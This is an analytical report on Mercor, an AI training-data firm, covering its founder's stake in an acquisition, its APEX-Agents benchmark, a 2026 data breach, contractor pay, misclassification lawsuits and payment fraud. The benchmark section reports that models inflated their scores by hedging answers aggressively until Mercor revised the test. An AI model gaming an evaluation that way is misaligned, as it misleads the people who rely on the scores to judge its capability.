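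Foody owned part of Deeptune himself. He had invested in its $43 million round in March, which the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led, and he told Lazarus that a future acquisition was largely why he invested. He therefore stood to gain from a high price that Mercor's shareholders would have to pay. The sum was probably minor to him, since his Mercor shares are worth billions, but Mercor did not disclose the price. The Next Web noted that public reporting had not established whether the board or outside investors reviewed his stake before the deal.

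### Could the models outgrow the experts?

If models learn to do professional work as well as the people who teach them, labs may stop paying those people. Mercor measures how close models are to that point with *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a set of 480 tasks written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. An agent has to work through realistic files and applications, and it passes a task only if it gets full marks on the rubric at the first attempt. The best of the eight agents tested in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the tasks.

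Gemini 4 Argon has the latest leading score, 82.4%, according to Mercor's *APEX newsletter*. The two results are not strictly comparable because Mercor revised the test in September. Mercor (2026) explains that models had been raising their scores by hedging their answers aggressively, and the new version no longer rewards noncommittal answers. That change should lower scores, while clearer task instructions and better tools probably raise them. The revised test also has only 240 tasks, according to Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*. Still, the rise from 24% to 82% in less than a year is so large that the revision probably doesn't explain most of it.

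Mercor can reply that it writes harder tests when models master the old ones. The top score on OpenWorldEngineer, a set of long engineering and research problems listed in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, is 54.6%. Benchmarks also tend to make models look more capable than they are at a real job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks drawn from the work of the research organization Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

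Much of the economy also remains untested. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that only 208 of 923 American occupations have at least one task with five or more test questions. Coverage is good in computing and mathematics (29 of 36 occupations) and poor among healthcare practitioners (12 of 89). But Mercor designed the map to cover public tests that models have not yet mastered, so it leaves out the private tests that labs commission, including from Mercor, and overstates how much work is untested.

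So far, better models have not reduced demand. Mercor's run rate more than doubled in the first half of 2026, a year in which models became able to pass most of its January test. Supply may be the harder problem. As models improve, fewer people can write tasks the models fail or spot mistakes in their answers. Mercor will have to compete for those people, which would make a 56% margin difficult to reach.

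### The data breach as a test of loyalty

Attackers entered Mercor's systems in March 2026 using malicious code planted in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. The hacking group Lapsus$ later claimed to have four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, a user database and identity-verification files, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The files reportedly included contractors' Social Security numbers, passport scans, interview recordings and facial biometrics. In June, Mercor said the breach had affected only a very limited subset of sensitive information and that it had no evidence of fraudulent use.

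The labs worried instead that the breach could help their competitors, since rubrics and task instructions show what a lab is working on. Fortune (2026) cited unconfirmed reports that the attackers might have reached customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

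Foody told Lazarus in July that every frontier lab had expanded its business with Mercor since the breach. He also claimed that all of the "Magnificent Seven", the largest American technology companies, were customers except Tesla. That group includes Meta. But two weeks later 茄子, citing Wired, wrote that Meta had not resumed work with Mercor. Foody may have counted Meta as a customer despite the pause, or 茄子 may have relied on an old report. Foody's November funding announcement does not mention Meta, and the public evidence doesn't show that it has resumed work.

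The growth since March shows that most labs were willing to stay. They may have regarded the breach as a fault Mercor could fix, whereas Scale's customers faced a lasting problem, a supplier partly owned by a competitor. This explanation seems more likely than Lazarus's suggestion that the labs may have had nowhere else to go at this scale, because Surge, Handshake and others were selling similar work, and customers had left Scale quickly the year before. Banks may be less forgiving than labs, and Mercor needs their business to meet its forecasts.

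Contractors sued Mercor almost immediately after the breach. HR Dive counted at least four class actions in the federal court for Northern California in April, and The Wall Street Journal counted at least seven by April 23, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. One covers more than 40,000 people. Another alleges that Mercor illegally shared applicants' background checks and other vetting data with partners, according to an excerpt from the Journal published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. If a court accepted that argument, Mercor might have to change how it vets experts, as well as pay damages.

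## What do the experts earn, and on what terms?

Mercor's experts earned an average of about $85 an hour in October 2025, and by July 2026 the company was advertising more than $95. Most get only a few hours of work a week, and the October figures come to about $350 a week for each person working. Experts are independent contractors with no guaranteed hours, and some have sued, arguing that they are really employees.

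### Payouts and headcounts

When Mercor raised money at a $10 billion valuation in October 2025, it was paying more than $1.5 million a day to over 30,000 contractors, according to Data Phoenix's *Mercor raises $350M at $10B valuation*. The daily total has grown since then. Foody wrote in March 2026 that it had passed $2 million, and Brazeal and Shimozawa gave the same figure in May. USVC, a Mercor investor, attributes a figure of more than $3 million to Foody in *Investing in Mercor*. Mercor advertised $4 million on its website in July. The latest figure, from its company page in October 2026, is "over $4 million".

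| Date | Paid out per day | Experts at work | Average hourly pay | Average weekly pay per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.5 million | 30,000 | $85 | $350 |
| May 2026 | $2 million | 30,000 | Not stated | $467 |
| Mid-2026 | $3 million | 30,000–40,000 | $100 | $525–700 |
| July 2026 | $4 million | Not stated | $95 | – |

The last column shows seven days' payouts divided by the number of experts working. It is approximate because Mercor gives most of these figures as minimums.

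By Sacra's counts, Mercor has hired only about 2% of the five million experts in its network, and 0.6% work in a given week. Forbes put the number recruited lower, at 50,000 in April 2026. Foody wrote in November 2026 that the five million were "getting paid to train frontier AI models", but that can't be literally true, because $4 million a day shared among them is 80 cents each.

### What the averages imply

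At $85 an hour, $1.5 million a day pays for about 17,600 hours of work, or 123,500 hours a week. Divided among 30,000 people, that is roughly four hours a week each. USVC's later figures give five to seven hours.

Four hours a week could be too low. Mercor hasn't explained how it calculates average pay, and it might average the rates on its contracts without weighting them by hours worked. If low-paid projects take up most of the hours, the real average is below $85 an hour. At $50 an hour, for example, the same money would buy seven hours a week for each person.

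The October payouts also look too large for the company's revenue. At $1.5 million a day, they would total $548 million a year, more than the $500 million run rate Foody had claimed a month earlier. At its 2025 gross margin of about 27%, Mercor would have needed a run rate of about $750 million to pay that much.

The $1.5 million a day probably includes weekends, although counting only the year's 260 weekdays would give $390 million, which would fit a run rate of about $534 million. *The horizon of expertise*, by Mercor's lead investor, Felicis, calls the figure an average per day, and Mercor's later figures clearly cover the whole week, since Brazeal and Shimozawa write of over $2 million a day and over $14 million a week. The $4 million figure from July also makes more sense if it includes weekends. Over a full year it comes to $1.46 billion, or 73% of the $2 billion run rate Mercor had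 just reported. Counting only weekdays gives 52%, well below the 60–70% of revenue that Sacra says goes to experts.

More likely, revenue had already outgrown the $500 million figure. In Wellfound's *Mercor careers*, a company profile on a jobs site, Mercor reported average growth of 11% a week in July 2025, 18% in August and 19% in September. If these figures refer to revenue, it grew about sevenfold in three months. Even if Mercor's annual run rate at the start of July was still the $100 million it had reported in March, it would have reached about $700 million by the end of September. Revenue for the whole of September, however, would have annualized to only about $490 million. Both of Mercor's claims could therefore be right, because the $500 million figure described a month that was already over.

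The same test casts some doubt on Sacra's estimate of a $3 billion run rate in October 2026. Even if only 60% of that went to experts, Mercor would have been paying them $4.9 million a day, but it was still advertising daily payouts of "over $4 million". The company may not have updated its page.

### Musen and Nova

Some specialists earn up to $200 an hour, according to Contrary Research, and Mercor has advertised $150 for poets. A project called Musen paid $21. About 5,000 people worked on it, tagging the contents of Instagram videos for Meta, according to Dzieza's (2026) Verge feature, reposted as *你可能會是下個目標*.

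On November 11, 2025, Mercor told workers on its Musen project that it was ending because its scope had changed. They had expected it to run until December. The company then offered them places on a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour, according to Ngo (2025) in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. Workers who moved said the tasks were nearly identical. They could no longer message one another directly, and all but two of the project's chat channels were gone.

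Mercor promised workers in an email that Nova would bring "greater earning stability and consistent access to work", and AI Productivity also quotes a promise of higher caps on weekly hours. Foody said the company had made clear from the start that Musen was temporary. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, called the workers' claims inaccurate and declined to comment further.

Some people could have earned more on Nova by working more hours. Someone who worked 20 hours a week on Musen earned $420, and would have needed just over 26 hours on Nova, or 31% more, to earn the same. Mercor has not published how many hours Nova's workers got. Nova's rate was also below California's minimum wage, then $16.50 an hour, which applies to employees but not to genuine contractors.

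If 5,000 people worked 20 hours a week, cutting their pay by $5 an hour would save $500,000 a week. The price Meta paid for the two projects is not public, so Mercor may have kept the difference or Meta may have demanded a lower price.

The $85 average is a poor guide to what any one worker earns. If Musen's 5,000 workers put in ten hours a week, everyone else at Mercor must have averaged about $129 an hour. At 20 hours a week, everyone else would have had to average $357 an hour, far above even the top rate Contrary Research gives for specialists. Either Musen provided little work or Mercor gave it little weight when calculating the average. The later increase to $95 doesn't necessarily mean anyone got a raise. Meta suspended its work with Mercor in spring 2026, and losing thousands of low-paid hours would have raised the average by itself.

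### Good pay, when there is work

Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data. One of them, Katya, a former journalist who had moved into marketing, enjoyed her first Mercor project and thought the pay was very good. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and soon cancelled it. Her next offer came at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes later. A third project was much like the first, but had harder tasks and paid $8 an hour less. Nearly everyone Dzieza spoke to described growing demands, tighter time limits and falling pay as projects went on.

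Tighter time limits can cut a worker's pay even if the hourly rate stays the same. A retail specialist saw the target for one type of task fall from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. Mercor's policy is to pay for all honestly logged hours, but workers noticed that colleagues who admitted to running over sometimes disappeared from the project. Chris, a television producer, began turning off the tracking software and finishing tasks unpaid. Someone who needed eight hours and logged three and a half would earn 44% of the advertised rate.

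Experts also spend time waiting for work. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, spent five weeks expecting a project to start at any moment. When tasks arrived, often in the evening, she had to stop whatever she was doing because faster workers would otherwise take them.

Other experts are delighted with the money. One told a columnist that they would never earn as much again (Advisor Perspectives, *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*, 2026). Melania Poonacha, a San Francisco hospital pediatrician, logs ten hours a week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). Some people find longer-term work. Futurism cites a video editor who had been captioning and rating clips for Mercor for six months. Longreads quotes Dzieza on a playwright who was making $10,000 a month from training AI. At $85 an hour, that would take about 27 hours a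 week.

How much these terms matter to an expert probably depends largely on what other income they have. A doctor with a salary can ignore a message on a Sunday night, but Chris had no other income. Mercor has not published how many of its experts have other income, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Still, an average of four hours a week suggests that most experts either treat Mercor as a sideline or get less work than they want.

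### Contractors or employees?

In California, Mercor's experts have a right to the minimum wage, overtime, breaks and repayment of business expenses only if they are employees rather than contractors.

In October 2025 a group of AI trainers filed a class action in California against Mercor and OpenAI. They accuse the companies of deliberately misclassifying employees as contractors and failing to pay overtime, provide meal breaks or reimburse expenses. They also object to the monitoring software on their own computers and seek civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. In its 2026 profile of Mercor, Contrary Research described the litigation as active.

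A second suit, White v. Mercor.io Corporation, followed in federal court in Texas on May 8, 2026. It alleges that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). In June, in the latest step reported, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Arbitration is private and often handles one person's claim at a time, so if the judge agrees, the court may never decide whether the 30,000 are employees.

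There are good arguments both for and against treating Mercor's experts as contractors rather than employees. They can turn down projects, and many work only part-time, as contractors often do. But Mercor tracks their time to the second and sets targets for each task, and some workers told Dzieza that managers made them attend video meetings, which looks more like an employer's control. California law generally also requires a contractor's work to fall outside the company's usual business. Brazeal and Shimozawa describe Mercor as a marketplace that bills labs for access to talent, which would help its case. But Mercor also sells the data its experts produce, so a court might well find that their work is part of its usual business.

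Losing could be expensive, because American employers pay 7.65% of most wages in Social Security and Medicare taxes. On payouts of $1.46 billion a year, that would be about $112 million if every expert worked in the United States. The actual tax would be much lower, since India was Mercor's largest source of talent in late 2025, but back pay and benefits would add to the total. Overtime might also cost more than you would expect from the low average hours, because California requires it after eight hours in a day and one worker told Dzieza about a project with several 16-hour days.

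Mercor's rival Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million over similar claims, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. The settlement doesn't decide whether the workers were employees.

### Fraudulent bonuses and false identities

Mercor's payment controls were weak in 2025. Forbes reports that the manager of its Anthropic account recruited his father and brother as experts and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. The payments came to light in late December, after someone found that contractors on several projects had received more than Mercor billed Anthropic. Mercor fired the manager. Hagberg told Forbes that the company had recovered the fraudulent payments and that customers had lost no money.

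A former employee gave a more sympathetic account in Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor*, saying the father was a computer scientist who did most of the work on the project. According to the employee, Mercor had no system for paying contractors daily, so the manager often used the payment app Venmo and recorded the transfers as special bonuses. The employee called this an open secret, but Hagberg said the founders did not know about it. The manager declined to comment. The accounts differ on whether the father earned the money, but in both, a manager hired relatives and sent them large sums for some time before anyone stopped him.

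The amount was small for a company paying out more than $1.5 million a day, and Mercor has since tightened its controls. Brazeal and Shimozawa report that the platform now permanently records who issued each bonus and why, and that large payments need approval. These measures should make a repeat harder, but they would not catch transfers made outside the platform, such as the Venmo payments. In May 2026 Mercor was still building spending limits for individual experts and software to detect patterns of fraud.

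Forbes also reports unproven suspicions among Mercor employees that North Korean operatives were working for the company with stolen credentials. Mercor checks identities through an outside service, Persona, but someone using a real lawyer's stolen details might still get through. A lab would then be paying for legal expertise that person may not have, and letting them see its tasks.

Genuine experts can also spoil the data by using AI. Data companies forbid this because labs are paying for human judgment, but the retail specialist with the shrinking time limit admitted asking chatbots for help and then using another to make the result sound human. Foody wrote in March 2026 that Mercor's fraud team was teaching an AI agent to spot cheating in interviews. Cheating on the work itself may be harder to stop while tight deadlines give otherwise honest experts a reason to do it.
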